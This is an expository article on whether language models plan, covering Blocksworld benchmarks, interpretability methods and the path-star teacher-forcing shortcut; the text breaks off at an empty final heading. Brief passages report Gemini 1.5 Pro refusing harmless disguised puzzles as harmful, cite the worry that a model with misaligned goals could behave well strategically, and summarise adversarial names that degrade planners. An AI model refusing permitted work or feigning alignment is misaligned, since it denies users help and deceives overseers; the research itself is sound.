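# Planning failures and evidence of internal lookahead in language models

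## Next-token training, planning and the question of represented outcomes

A language model is a neural network that writes text one small piece at a time. Researchers have argued for several years about whether these models can plan, which means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. Some of the evidence comes from planning tests that models failed. The rest comes from studies of their internal workings, which have found information inside the model about a later word or move before it produced an earlier one.

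In Blocksworld, a standard planning test, the solver gets a description of a few stacked blocks and has to list the moves that rearrange them. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, gave language models 600 such problems with three to five blocks each, and the best ordinary model solved 62.6% of them. When they disguised the wording but left the underlying problems unchanged, no ordinary model reached 5%, and most solved none unless the prompt included a worked example.

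Those scores no longer describe the best systems. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) reports results on 360 much harder tasks. GPT-3.5 solved none of them and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, against 234 for the best conventional planning program in the comparison. But Gemini 3.1 Pro generates thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers, so its success is little evidence of what a model can work out before it writes anything down.

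In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight Anthropic model, as it completed a rhyming couplet. The first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model's second line ended in "rabbit". Internal activity representing "rabbit" was present at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. One might expect a model that can choose a rhyme several words early to also solve a planning problem with four blocks.

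### How a language model produces text

Text enters the network as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or special characters. The network turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and sends the vectors through a stack of layers, several dozen of them in a large model. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a component called the MLP, for "multi-layer perceptron", transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their output to the vector and leave the old contents in the sum, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out in their survey of the field:

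new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

A hidden state is the vector at one layer and one token position. A forward pass is one run through all the layers, and it produces a probability for each possible next token.

To generate text, a program picks a token using those probabilities, appends it and runs the network again on the longer text. A model that conditions each token on the tokens before it is called autoregressive. Each layer can use hidden states from earlier positions, but only those from lower layers. Attention in layer 31 can use layer 30's hidden state at an earlier token, but attention in layer 10 cannot. Passing a state from one token to the next therefore uses up a layer. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues, 2026) points out that the network can pass a state from token to token only until it runs out of layers. To keep a plan through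 a long answer, it has to look back to the position where the plan formed, work the plan out again from the prompt, or write it into the text.

During training, the network predicts each token of a correct text from the correct tokens before it, never from its own earlier predictions. This is called teacher forcing. For a problem p with the correct answer r₁, r₂, …, rₙ, training adjusts the network to maximize the sum of log P(rᵢ | p, r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁) over all n tokens. At generation time, the network has only the problem and the tokens it has written so far.

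### What the chain rule settles

People who doubt that next-token predictors can plan often suspect the format itself. The best reply is a piece of elementary probability, the chain rule:

P(r | p) = P(r₁ | p) × P(r₂ | p, r₁) × … × P(rₙ | p, r₁, …, rₙ₋₁)

The probability of a whole answer equals the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. This follows from the definition of conditional probability, so it holds for any distribution over sequences, whether they are sonnets or perfect Blocksworld solutions. Sampling one token at a time from a predictor that outputs exactly these conditional probabilities therefore yields every complete answer with the right frequency. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) accept in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* that some next-token predictor can represent any given distribution over sequences.

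The rule also involves a kind of foresight, because the first factor, P(r₁ | p), is the total probability of all complete answers that begin with r₁. If every correct plan for a problem opens with the same move, a perfect predictor gives that move probability 1, even if the reason for making it lies twenty moves later.

The chain rule shows only what is possible in principle. It does not guarantee that a network with a fixed number of layers can compute the first factor in one forward pass, or that training will find parameters that do so. It also leaves open how a successful network computes these probabilities. The network might represent the later steps, or it might apply a memorised rule that happens to give the right opening.

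A common objection to next-token prediction is that small errors accumulate. If a model gets each token wrong with probability 0.01, the chance of at least one mistake in 200 tokens is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.87. Bachmann and Nagarajan think there is a deeper problem. A model with a 1% error rate has learned the task and only makes occasional mistakes in carrying it out, which a program that checks each step and backtracks might correct. They worry more that training never produces an accurate predictor in the first place. Teacher forcing shows the network the correct earlier tokens of the answer, so training can reward it for predicting the next token from those instead of solving the problem, which is known as the Clever Hans cheat.

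### Tools for looking inside

Researchers examine and alter a network's hidden states to find out whether it represented a later step while it produced an earlier one, because test scores cannot show this.

A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers fit to a model's hidden states without changing the model. They collect hidden states h at a chosen layer and position from many texts, and label each with the property of interest, such as the rhyme word the model went on to write. Then they fit a matrix W and an offset b so that softmax(Wh + b), where softmax turns scores into probabilities, favours the right label. If the probe also works on new texts, the property is decodable at that layer and position. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, fitted such probes on 1,000 couplets and tested them on 200 others. Researchers can check a probe by fitting a second one to randomly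 assigned labels. If the second does nearly as well, the first probe's accuracy is little evidence about the model.

Probes can also pick up information that the model never uses. Hidden states keep information from earlier processing that later layers may ignore. In a couplet, attention from the line break to the last word of the first line will copy information about that word's sound to the line break, whether or not any later computation uses it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that only writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future tokens, even though the task requires no planning. In experiments reported in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), probes reliably recovered linguistic properties from models that could not use those properties for their task.

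Activation patching tests whether the model uses the information. Suppose one couplet's first line ends in "fright" and another's ends in a word with a different sound. Researchers run the model on the second couplet and save the hidden state at the line break. They then run it on the first couplet, replace the hidden state at the same place with the saved one, and let the run continue. If the new line rhymes with the second couplet, the saved state carried rhyme information that the model relies on. Researchers measure the effect as the difference in a score, such as the model's preference for the original answer, between the normal and patched runs. Finding no effect is harder to interpret, because networks often hold the same information in several places and can use another copy.

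Steering adds a vector to a hidden state instead of replacing the state with a recorded one. Researchers often compute the mean hidden state over texts where the model behaves one way, for instance by refusing a request, and subtract the mean over texts where it behaves the other way. The difference is a direction v. While the model writes, they add αv to a hidden state h, where α sets the strength. A consistent change in behaviour is evidence that the direction has causal influence. But Barez and colleagues caution that steering may work through unintended pathways, and that a direction found on one kind of text may fail on another.

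In an ablation experiment, researchers remove part of a model and observe what breaks. Single neurons are poor targets because many respond to several unrelated concepts, so researchers first break the activity down into features that each, ideally, stand for one concept. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that rebuilds a hidden state from a few active features out of a very large set. A transcoder also uses a few active features, but it predicts an MLP's output from its input. Researchers label features by looking at the texts that activate them most strongly. They can then ablate a feature by setting it to zero, or multiply it to see the effect of strengthening it. The method's main weakness is that the auxiliary network only approximates the original. Lindsey and colleagues used one with 30 million features and found that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter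 of the prompts they tried.

### From decodable information to choosing by outcome

Finding "rabbit" with a probe at the line break shows only that information about a future token can be decoded there. Showing that the representation is causally active requires changing it and seeing the output change as predicted. Information can be decodable without affecting the output. In most of the open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) that Ma and Rui tested, the rhyme was either hard to decode at the line break or had almost no effect there.

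Hanna and Ameisen speak of planning only when a model's representation of a later word also shapes the words leading up to it. For example, the natural way to finish "Someone who handles financial records is" is "an accountant", so the model must write "an" first. Forward planning occurs if a representation of "accountant", formed by the time the model has read "is", causes the model to write "accountant" two words later. Backward planning occurs if the same representation also causes the model to write "an". In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a representation of Austin may form at "Texas", and removing it may stop the model from writing "Austin". But "is" would follow "Texas" whatever the capital was called, so the representation did not shape the wording before "Austin".

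Hanna and Ameisen tested the accountant case and others like it on open-weight Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The two smallest models always wrote "a". Only the largest wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it. Using transcoders, they found features for the planned word that fed into other features promoting the right article. Setting the planned-word features to zero on items a model had got right lowered the probability of "an". Multiplying the same kind of features by five on items a model had got wrong raised that probability sharply, even in the 4-billion and 8-billion models that usually failed. Where "a" was correct, the interventions did almost nothing, presumably because the models write "a" by default.

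Hanna and Ameisen repeated the interventions with all the other features frozen to test whether the accountant feature raises the score of "an" only directly, through a coincidence of geometry. The effects became much weaker, so a good part of the influence runs through intermediate features. The accountant case therefore looks like real, if very short, backward planning.

A learned connection from "accountant" to "an" would produce all of these results without any representation of where "a" would have led, so the experiment does not show that the model wrote "an" because of what would follow. To choose by outcome, a model must select an action because of what it represents as following from that action, compared with what would follow from the alternatives. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard close to this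 one for a network that plays a box-pushing puzzle. It counts an agent as planning only if the agent forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence. Hanna and Ameisen's definition has no evaluation step, so a finding of "planning" in one study may not count as planning in the other. Experiments on animals test for the comparison through behaviour, for example by moving the water in a maze and watching whether a rat stops going to the old spot. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) cites this test as a way to tell goal-directed behaviour from habit.

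The distinction matters for attributing goals to a model because good behaviour is ambiguous evidence. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that a system with misaligned internal goals could still behave well whenever that served those goals. Sen Sharma and colleagues therefore look for goals in internal states that precede and guide action. A state that only correlates with the later text would fail that test.

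## Language models on classical planning problems

Most of the evidence that language models could not plan comes from classical planning, a field of AI decades older than the models. In a classical planning problem, the solver gets a full description of the starting situation, and each action always has the same effect. Programs called planners solve these problems by systematic search, so researchers can use them as a standard of comparison for language models.

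### A problem with three blocks

A classical planning problem has three parts, which Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022), in *PlanBench*, write as ⟨D, I, G⟩. D is the domain, meaning the kinds of facts that can be true or false and the actions available. I is the initial state and G is the goal. A state is the list of facts that are true at one moment. Each action a has preconditions, which must be true before it can happen, and effects, which are the facts it adds and the facts it deletes:

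new state = (old state without the facts a deletes) plus the facts a adds

A plan is a sequence of actions that starts from I, respects every precondition and ends in a state where all of G is true. Blocksworld has one hand and four actions:

| Action | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up x | x is clear, x is on the table, hand is empty | holding x | all three preconditions |
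| Put down x | holding x | x is clear, x is on the table, hand is empty | holding x |
| Unstack x from y | x is on y, x is clear, hand is empty | holding x, y is clear | all three preconditions |
| Stack x on y | holding x, y is clear | x is on y, x is clear, hand is empty | both preconditions |

Suppose block C sits on block A, block B stands beside them on the table, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The hand can start by unstacking C or by picking up B. Picking up B is tempting, because the next move can put B on C and complete half of the goal. But A is then at the bottom of the pile, and the solver has to take the pile apart to reach it. The shortest plan starts with C:

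1. Unstack C from A.
2. Put down C.
3. Pick up B.
4. Stack B on C.
5. Pick up A.
6. Stack A on B.

Researchers usually write such problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. A domain file defines the facts and actions, and a task file lists the objects, the initial state and the goal. A program called a validator can then check a plan without human judgement. It goes through the plan in order, checking each action's preconditions and updating the list of facts. It would reject a plan that began "pick up B, stack B on C, pick up A" at the third action, because C is still on top of A. In most tests any valid plan counts, even a needlessly long one. Optimal planning, which requires a shortest plan, is harder.

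In Blocksworld, three blocks can be arranged in 13 ways and ten blocks in almost 59 million. An easy way to solve any Blocksworld problem is to put every block on the table, then build each tower from the bottom up. This gives the shortest plan for the three-block problem, but finding short plans is harder in general. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) likens the structure of Blocksworld to a path-star graph, in which several equally long arms leave one start node and only one of them ends at the goal.

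### The sceptical results

PlanBench contains roughly 26,000 test prompts, but its 600 small Blocksworld problems became the standard test. With one solved example in the prompt, InstructGPT-3 solved 41 of them and GPT-4 solved 206. Valmeekam and colleagues also gave GPT-4 the simpler task of describing the state that a list of legal actions would produce from a given starting state, and it was correct in only 191 of 600 cases. A model that makes mistakes this often in tracking the blocks will fail at planning even if it chooses its moves well.

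Subbarao Kambhampati, whose group at Arizona State University built PlanBench, argued in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) that the scores could be explained by "approximate retrieval", in which language models piece together a likely answer from similar text they have seen. This can look like reasoning. To tell the two apart, his group changed the names of the actions and objects. The change makes no difference to a planner, which treats names as arbitrary labels, but it removes most of the familiar text a model could draw on.

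In Mystery Blocksworld, the best-known disguised version of Blocksworld, "attack" means picking up a block, "feast" means unstacking one, and "harmony" means that the hand is empty. GPT-4 solved 206 of 600 problems in the original version but only 26 in the disguised one. It still solved only 10% when Valmeekam and colleagues added a key that translated every term back into blocks, so trouble with the vocabulary does not fully explain the drop.

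Mystery Blocksworld's disguise is flawed because words like "attack" have their own associations. Gemini 1.5 Pro got no score on the test because it refused to answer, calling the request harmful. Random strings of letters and digits avoid this problem, and the group used them to test OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024.

OpenAI trained o1-preview to write out long reasoning before answering, and it did far better than earlier models. It solved 587 of the 600 ordinary problems, 317 of the Mystery versions and 224 of the versions with random strings. The random-string result is hard to explain as retrieval of familiar text. Valmeekam and colleagues accepted that o1 was a different kind of system, which they called a large reasoning model.

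They also tested o1-preview on 110 larger problems, with 6 to 20 blocks and shortest plans of at least 20 steps. It solved 23.6%, and most of the ones it solved needed fewer than 28 steps. They then made 100 problems impossible by adding a contradictory goal. The model correctly labelled 27 of them impossible and wrote a full plan for 54. In one case, its output justified the plan on the ground that a goal condition had been true at some point along the way. o1-preview took 40 seconds per problem and cost $42 per hundred, while the planner Fast Downward solved all 600 original problems on a personal computer in about a quarter of a second each.

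### The constant-time argument

Besides citing scores, sceptics argued from how language models work. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model spends a constant amount of time on each token, and concludes that such a system "cannot possibly be doing principled reasoning on its own". Its example is the question of whether a theorem follows from a set of statements in first-order logic. No procedure can answer every such question within a fixed time, and a correct procedure will run forever on some of them. A language model that has to answer in one word uses the same number of layers however hard the question is.

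This argument about limits is sound for a single token. The amount of computation isn't strictly constant, because attention does more work on a longer prompt, but the number of layers, and so the number of sequential steps, stays the same. If a family of problems needs longer and longer chains of dependent steps, one forward pass will fail on the long ones unless a shortcut exists. Consistent with this, *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) finds that larger models can plan only marginally deeper without writing anything down.

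A limit on the amount of search doesn't rule out search. A chess program that always looks exactly three moves ahead does a bounded amount of work per move, but it still searches. The argument therefore leaves open the possibility that a model looks ahead before it writes a token, as long as the lookahead fits inside the network's layers.

The argument also doesn't apply to a model that writes at length before it answers. A thousand tokens of reasoning give the model a thousand forward passes in sequence, with the text as its memory. A computer's processor similarly runs long programs as many instructions that each take a small, bounded time. In Blocksworld, a model can write down where every block is after each move and then choose the next one, which is a much smaller problem than choosing all the moves at once. On Mystery problems, o1-preview wrote more reasoning when the shortest plan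 was longer, until it seemed to hit a cap.

Kambhampati and colleagues anticipated this reply, saying in a footnote that asking for step-by-step reasoning, or training a model to produce it, changes the nature of the original prompt or training. That may be true, but then their conclusion applies to models that answer immediately and has little bearing on next-token prediction in general. In 2024 they could at least add that step-by-step prompting had barely helped ordinary models plan. Whether a model uses its written reasoning well is an empirical question.

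### Frontier models against competition planners

Reasoning models improved quickly after o1, though not all at once. *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (Goebel and Zips, 2025) compared nine models with Fast Downward on 93 problems from past planning competitions. The two best, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its "thinking" mode, each solved 63.4%. They did well at stacking blocks and running elevators but badly at mixing drinks and tidying a house, where objects get in each other's way.

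Corrêa and colleagues set a much harder test. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, so that no model could have seen the solutions. The Blocksworld tasks had up to 477 blocks, compared with five in the usual PlanBench set. Other domains involved delivering packages, directing planetary rovers, or making sandwiches for children with allergies. Each model received the PDDL files, two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt per task and no tools, so it could not run a planner or any other code. The conventional planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory for each task.

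The researchers then replaced every name with a random string and ran the models again. This table gives the number of tasks solved out of 360:

| System | Original names | Scrambled names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
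| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Scorpion Maidu and DecStar each won a track of the 2023 competition, and LAMA is an older planner that earlier studies of language models used for comparison. The best models are therefore level with strong planners on these tasks. The order at the top matters less, because Gemini 3.1 Pro leads by only eleven tasks and each model had one attempt. Gemini's score in the package-delivery domain rose from 30 to 34 when the names were random, so differences of a few tasks could well be due to chance.

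Results also varied widely between domains, which the totals don't show. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 of the sandwich tasks, compared with 31 for the best planner, and all 45 tasks in a domain about collecting spanners, compared with 38. It also led in Blocksworld and in a floor-painting domain. Planners led in the other four. In the rovers domain, LAMA solved 34 tasks and Gemini solved 16. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes through a maze, the best planner solved 22 and Gemini solved 15. The models did best where a plan repeats a similar short pattern many times, which may be easier to keep up over hundreds of steps than solving a maze where one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

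Every model that had solved any tasks solved fewer when the names were scrambled. GPT-5 solved about a quarter fewer and DeepSeek-R1 about 40% fewer. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) takes such drops to confirm that recent progress depends on world knowledge rather than symbolic search. That conclusion is too strong for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which solved less than 6% fewer tasks. If it depended mainly on familiar names, its performance should have collapsed, as GPT-4.1's did.

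A better objection is that scrambled names do not hide a problem's structure. In its written reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro consistently recognised Blocksworld, floor painting, Sokoban and package delivery, but never the other four domains. It recognised Sokoban, for example, by noticing that the rules describe pushing boxes around a grid. Memories of the domains it recognised might have helped it, but its scores do not suggest that this made much difference. It lost seven tasks in total across those domains and seven across the others. A model may also draw on something familiar without naming it, so its written reasoning cannot rule out memory altogether.

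The language models use far more computing resources than the planners, which run on a single processor core and typically finish in seconds. DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics memory to run, and Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used all 65,536 of its allowed reasoning tokens on one task. A language model also cannot guarantee that its plan is valid, so someone has to check it. Corrêa and colleagues did not test optimal planning, where they say conventional planners still have a decisive advantage.

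### Where recent models still fail

Models did much worse in other recent tests, including one on what may be the easiest possible version of Sokoban. *SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) used straight corridors with the player at one end, the goal at the other and a single box in between. The player only has to walk in one direction and stop at the right moment. DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5-mini and the open-weight GPT-oss 120B did reasonably well in short corridors, but consistently did worse once the solution took more than about 25 moves. In long corridors, the models often repeated the same action or thought until they ran out of tokens.

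Monti and colleagues' analysis suggests that the models fail on long corridors because they miscount the squares, although the researchers suggest that the failures point to a basic limit on planning ahead. If a model has a small chance p of miscounting at each square, it gets a corridor of length ℓ right with probability roughly (1 − p)^ℓ. With p = 0.02, that is 82% for 10 squares and 13% for 100. The main score, which required an exact match with the correct sequence, and a second score, which gave partial credit, fell in a similar way. When the researchers let GPT-5-mini call a conventional planner, it improved only modestly, because it often gave the planner a corridor of the wrong length. A corridor offers almost no choices, so the test measures counting more than planning. The results also don't establish a general limit of 25 moves, because the models that Corrêa and colleagues tested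 wrote several valid plans of more than 200 steps.

Poorly chosen names in a planning problem can still greatly reduce a model's success rate. In *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, Obadinma and Zhu (2026) trained a small language model to invent names that make other models fail. On Blocksworld, these names lowered DeepSeek-R1's success rate from 89% to 33%, and that of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, from 92% to 40%. Random English words lowered o4-mini's rate to 44%, so the training added little in that case. Neither model is recent, and the study does not show how well Gemini 3.1 Pro would plan with names chosen to mislead it.

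The available evidence on newer models comes from other kinds of puzzle. In *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (2026), a model has to get from one Wikipedia page to another by following links. Gemini 3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on fewer than 30% of the hard cases. They tended to start with a sensible strategy, but they replanned badly after a wrong turn and got stuck in loops. *MindTopo* (2026) tests reasoning about topological properties, such as whether one shape encloses another. GPT-6 Astra had the highest planning average, at 49.8%. On the easy level it scored 82%, while people scored almost 100%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's planning average was about a fifth of its average on the benchmark's other reasoning tasks. Evidently, a model that matches the best planners on PDDL problems is not necessarily good at other kinds of planning.

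### What a planning score can show

A failed plan is weak evidence that a model never looks ahead. One wrong action makes a plan invalid, even if the model had a good reason for every other one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved none of the 600 Mystery problems without a worked example. Yet Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model of the same generation, represented "rabbit" before it wrote the line that ended in that word. Nobody could have detected this lookahead from the Mystery score, because the score depends on many other abilities, such as keeping track of which facts are true.

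Models can also contain information that their answers don't reflect. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked open-weight models of up to 27 billion parameters separate questions about planning problems, such as what an action would change or whether a fact could ever become true. They fitted linear probes to the hidden states to predict whether a proposed answer was valid. The probes were right 66% of the time on average, compared with 50% for the models' own judgements. For questions about the state after an action, the probes reached 88%. Part of the gap is probably due to the probes being trained on labelled examples. Even so, a wrong answer to one of these questions does not show that the model lacked the relevant information.

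On questions about what could ever become true, the probes did worse too, and neither larger models nor longer reasoning helped much. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models may largely lack the ability to work this out. Evidence from the hidden states also supports this conclusion, which makes their case stronger than one based on scores alone.

Success is ambiguous for a different reason, which is that a valid plan doesn't show how the model found it. A solver can solve any Blocksworld problem by unstacking everything and rebuilding from the table, without ever comparing two possible first moves. Corrêa and colleagues report that Gemini 3.1 Pro often used this method. Another model might reach the same plan by trying alternatives in its written reasoning, or by working out a few moves inside a forward pass before it writes the first one. A validator accepts all of these plans because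 it checks only the actions.

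## How teacher forcing can teach a shortcut instead of planning

A large language model can fail a planning test for many reasons, so we can't tell from the score whether next-token training was at fault. Bachmann and Nagarajan therefore trained models on a small puzzle that requires little besides lookahead. They argue that teacher forcing can leave a model unable to solve the kind of problem it was trained on, however much data it gets.

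### Compounding errors are a different problem

The older criticism of next-token prediction is that small errors accumulate over a long answer. In a stronger version of this criticism, a model's first mistake also puts it in a situation its training never covered, which leads to more mistakes.

Both versions assume that training has produced an accurate predictor. But in the failure Bachmann and Nagarajan describe, the model does no better than chance at one crucial token near the start of the answer, and makes almost no mistakes after it. A program that checks the answer could still try every option at that token, but then the program would be doing the planning instead of the model.

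The two problems also affect test results differently. Compounding errors lower accuracy more on long answers than on short ones, whereas a failure at a single early token lowers it by the same amount at any length.

### A path-star graph with ten nodes

The puzzle uses path-star graphs, whose equally long arms all leave one start node. The model receives a list of the graph's edges in random order, the start node and a goal node at the end of one arm. It has to write out the arm that leads to the goal. Here is a small example with three arms:

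Edges: 9→4, 6→3, 1→10, 2→9, 6→8, 7→5, 8→1, 6→2, 3→7

Start: 6. Goal: 10. Correct answer: 6, 8, 1, 10.

Every problem has new node numbers and a new order of edges, so a model gains nothing by remembering that 8 came after 6. During training, teacher forcing shows the model the correct answer up to the token it has to predict:

| Token to predict | Correct answer so far | Easiest way to predict it |
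|---|---|---|
| 6 | nothing | Copy the start node from the question |
| 8 | 6 | No shortcut, because three edges leave node 6 |
| 1 | 6, 8 | Find the one edge that leaves node 8 |
| 10 | 6, 8, 1 | Find the one edge that leaves node 1, or copy the goal |

Only predicting the 8 requires lookahead. The revealed 6 leads to 2, 3 and 8, so the model has to use the goal to choose among them.

One way to find the path is to follow each arm to its end and see which one reaches 10. Working backwards from 10 is much easier because it involves no choices. The only edge into 10 comes from 1, and the only edge into 1 comes from 8, which is next to the start. But the answer has to begin at the start node, so the model must take these backward steps internally before it writes the 8.

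### How the shortcut uses up the training signal

The training loss is the sum, over the tokens of the answer, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token. Early in training, the network learns to look up the latest revealed node in the edge list and output the node that follows it, a simple rule that works for most of the answer. Bachmann and Nagarajan named this rule the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that appeared to do sums by tapping its hoof but gave wrong answers when its coach was not there to give it unintended signals.

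Once the network has learned the rule, it gives the correct later nodes a probability of almost 1, so their losses fall to almost zero and they have almost no further effect on its parameters. To predict the 1 from the question alone, the network would have to learn to step back from 10, which is half of the work needed to find the 8. It never has to learn this because its input during training already includes the correct 8.

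Almost all of the remaining loss comes from predicting the 8. A network that spreads its probability evenly over the start's three neighbours has a loss of log 3, or about 1.1, on that token. More data does not restore the lost training signal, because the lookup rule works just as well on every new problem.

At test time, the model no longer gets the correct answer as input. It picks one of the three neighbours at random and follows that arm to its end, so two times out of three it writes a valid path to the wrong node.

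### Why the first node is hard to learn on its own

The network could still use the loss on the first node after the start to learn how to find that node. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that this is extremely hard, because a partly correct method does not lower the loss.

Suppose the network has to build its method from several steps, choosing each step from a set of candidate operations. One candidate might be "find this node in the edge list and output the token just before it", and others might output a token further back. If a single step is wrong, the search lands on an arbitrary node and the final answer is no better than a guess, so a method with one wrong step has about the same loss as a method with every step wrong. Gradient descent, which trains the network by making small changes that lower the loss, therefore has little to guide it toward the right combination. With ten candidates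 per step, there are 10,000 combinations to search for a four-step method and 10¹⁹ for a nineteen-step one.

Proposition 3 in their paper generalizes this. Suppose that a task requires combining l operations from a set C of candidates, and that changing any one of these operations completely changes each of the first k tokens of the answer. Learning the task from those k tokens alone then takes time at least on the order of |C|^l, where |C| is the number of operations in C. In the path-star task, k is 1.

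The proposition holds only under certain assumptions:

- The network has no useful head start. Earlier training on worked examples of path-finding would provide one, and so would a tendency to use the same operation at every step, which cuts the search to about |C| possibilities.
- The training set is too small for the network to memorise every possible arrangement of the edges.
- The path is long enough. If only one node lies between the start and the goal, the network can find it with a single backward lookup.
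- The network has to learn the steps as a sequence. Some tasks, possibly including this one, also allow methods that work on many steps in parallel.

Bachmann and Nagarajan say they have no formal proof, so the proposition is best read as a careful statement of their intuition. The path-star task also repeats the same operation at every step, so it fits the first assumption poorly. The smallest graph in their experiments has eight edges, which can appear in 40,320 different orders. With 200,000 training examples, a network could in principle have memorised where to look for each order, but the networks did not learn to do even that.

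Hu, Ahn and colleagues (2024) proved in *The Belief State Transformer* that once a network has perfected the cheat, finding the first node is at least as hard as learning parity, which means deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd or even number of ones. To represent the string as a graph, they draw two arms side by side. For each 0 in the string the arms continue straight, and for each 1 they swap sides. The goal is at the far end of the upper side. If the arms swap an even number of times, the arm that reaches the goal also starts on the upper side, and otherwise it starts on the lower side. A model that always picks the right first node has therefore computed the parity.

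Parity is notoriously hard for networks to learn by gradient descent. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, proved that one version of gradient descent fails to learn it in networks with a single hidden layer. Their proof does not cover the much deeper networks trained on path-star graphs. Hu and colleagues showed only that some path-star graphs are as hard as parity, so a randomly drawn graph might be easier. Researchers therefore have good reason to expect the first node to be hard to learn, but they cannot fully explain why it is.

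### What happened when models trained on the task

Bachmann and Nagarajan tested three models. GPT-Mini is a 12-layer transformer that they trained from scratch. GPT-2 large has 36 layers and was pretrained on ordinary text. They included Mamba, a recurrent network without attention, to check that the problem was not specific to transformers. They trained each model on 200,000 graphs of one shape and tested it on new graphs of the same shape.

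With d arms, a model that picks an arm at random succeeds with probability 1/d. All three models scored close to this. With two arms of five nodes, counting the start node, they wrote the correct path in 48.5% to 49.8% of cases, compared with 19% to 20% for five arms and 8% to 10% for ten. Yet they had fitted these training sets perfectly, so they must have memorised the first node for each training graph without learning how to find it in a new one. The exception was graphs with twenty arms, where the models struggled to fit even the training data.

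Lengthening the two arms from five nodes to twenty made almost no difference, whereas compounding errors would have hurt performance more on longer arms. Given the correct first node, GPT-Mini wrote the rest of the path almost perfectly, even on arms of about 40 nodes.

A direct test of whether a model had learned the lookup rule was to start its answer with a randomly chosen neighbour of the start node. A model using the rule should follow that arm to its end, whether or not it leads to the goal. The models did so in 96% to 100% of cases, except on the graphs with twenty arms.

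The researchers then changed the training in three ways. In one version, GPT-2 large had to predict only the first node, so there were no later nodes to cheat on. In another, the models learned to write the path backwards from the goal. In the third, called teacherless training, the researchers replaced the revealed part of the answer with copies of a meaningless token, so the model had to predict every node from the question alone. This table gives GPT-2 large's accuracy in percent:

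| Graph | Standard training | First node only | Reversed path | Teacherless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 arms of 5 nodes | 48.9 | 50.2 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 2 arms of 20 nodes | 49.2 | 50.4 | 99.9 | 0.0 |
| 5 arms of 5 nodes | 19.4 | 18.9 | 99.6 | 99.0 |
| 10 arms of 5 nodes | 10.3 | 10.4 | 99.8 | 97.8 |
| 20 arms of 5 nodes | 3.5 | 4.5 | 99.9 | 0.0 |

GPT-2 large did no better when it had to learn only the first node. The shortcut therefore seems to leave the network with a problem that is hard to learn by itself, rather than doing active harm such as trapping it in a bad solution.

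Reversing the path made the task easy for all three models, except for GPT-Mini and Mamba on the graphs with twenty arms. But a model that writes 10, 1, 8, 6 never has to look ahead, because it can find each node with one lookup from the node it just wrote. The result shows that networks can learn to trace the path backward when each step has its own training target.

Teacherless training provides better evidence about lookahead. To write the 8 correctly, a teacherless model has to work back along the whole arm internally. GPT-2 large learned to do this on three of the five graph shapes in the table, so it had enough layers for those graphs, and standard training had failed to use them. During training on graphs with five arms, it became accurate on the later nodes first, which suggests it learned the path from the goal backwards. However, the method is unreliable. GPT-Mini succeeded only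 on the smallest graphs, and Mamba did not succeed on any. Models that failed usually scored zero, because without revealed nodes they could not even follow a wrong arm.

Other researchers have reproduced the main failure. In *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, Frydenlund (2024) used two million training graphs and ran each experiment eleven times, but no model learned the original task. The models were also given the correct earlier nodes during testing, so a difference between training and test conditions cannot explain the failure. Hu and colleagues found the same failure with eight million examples.

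### How much the cheat explains

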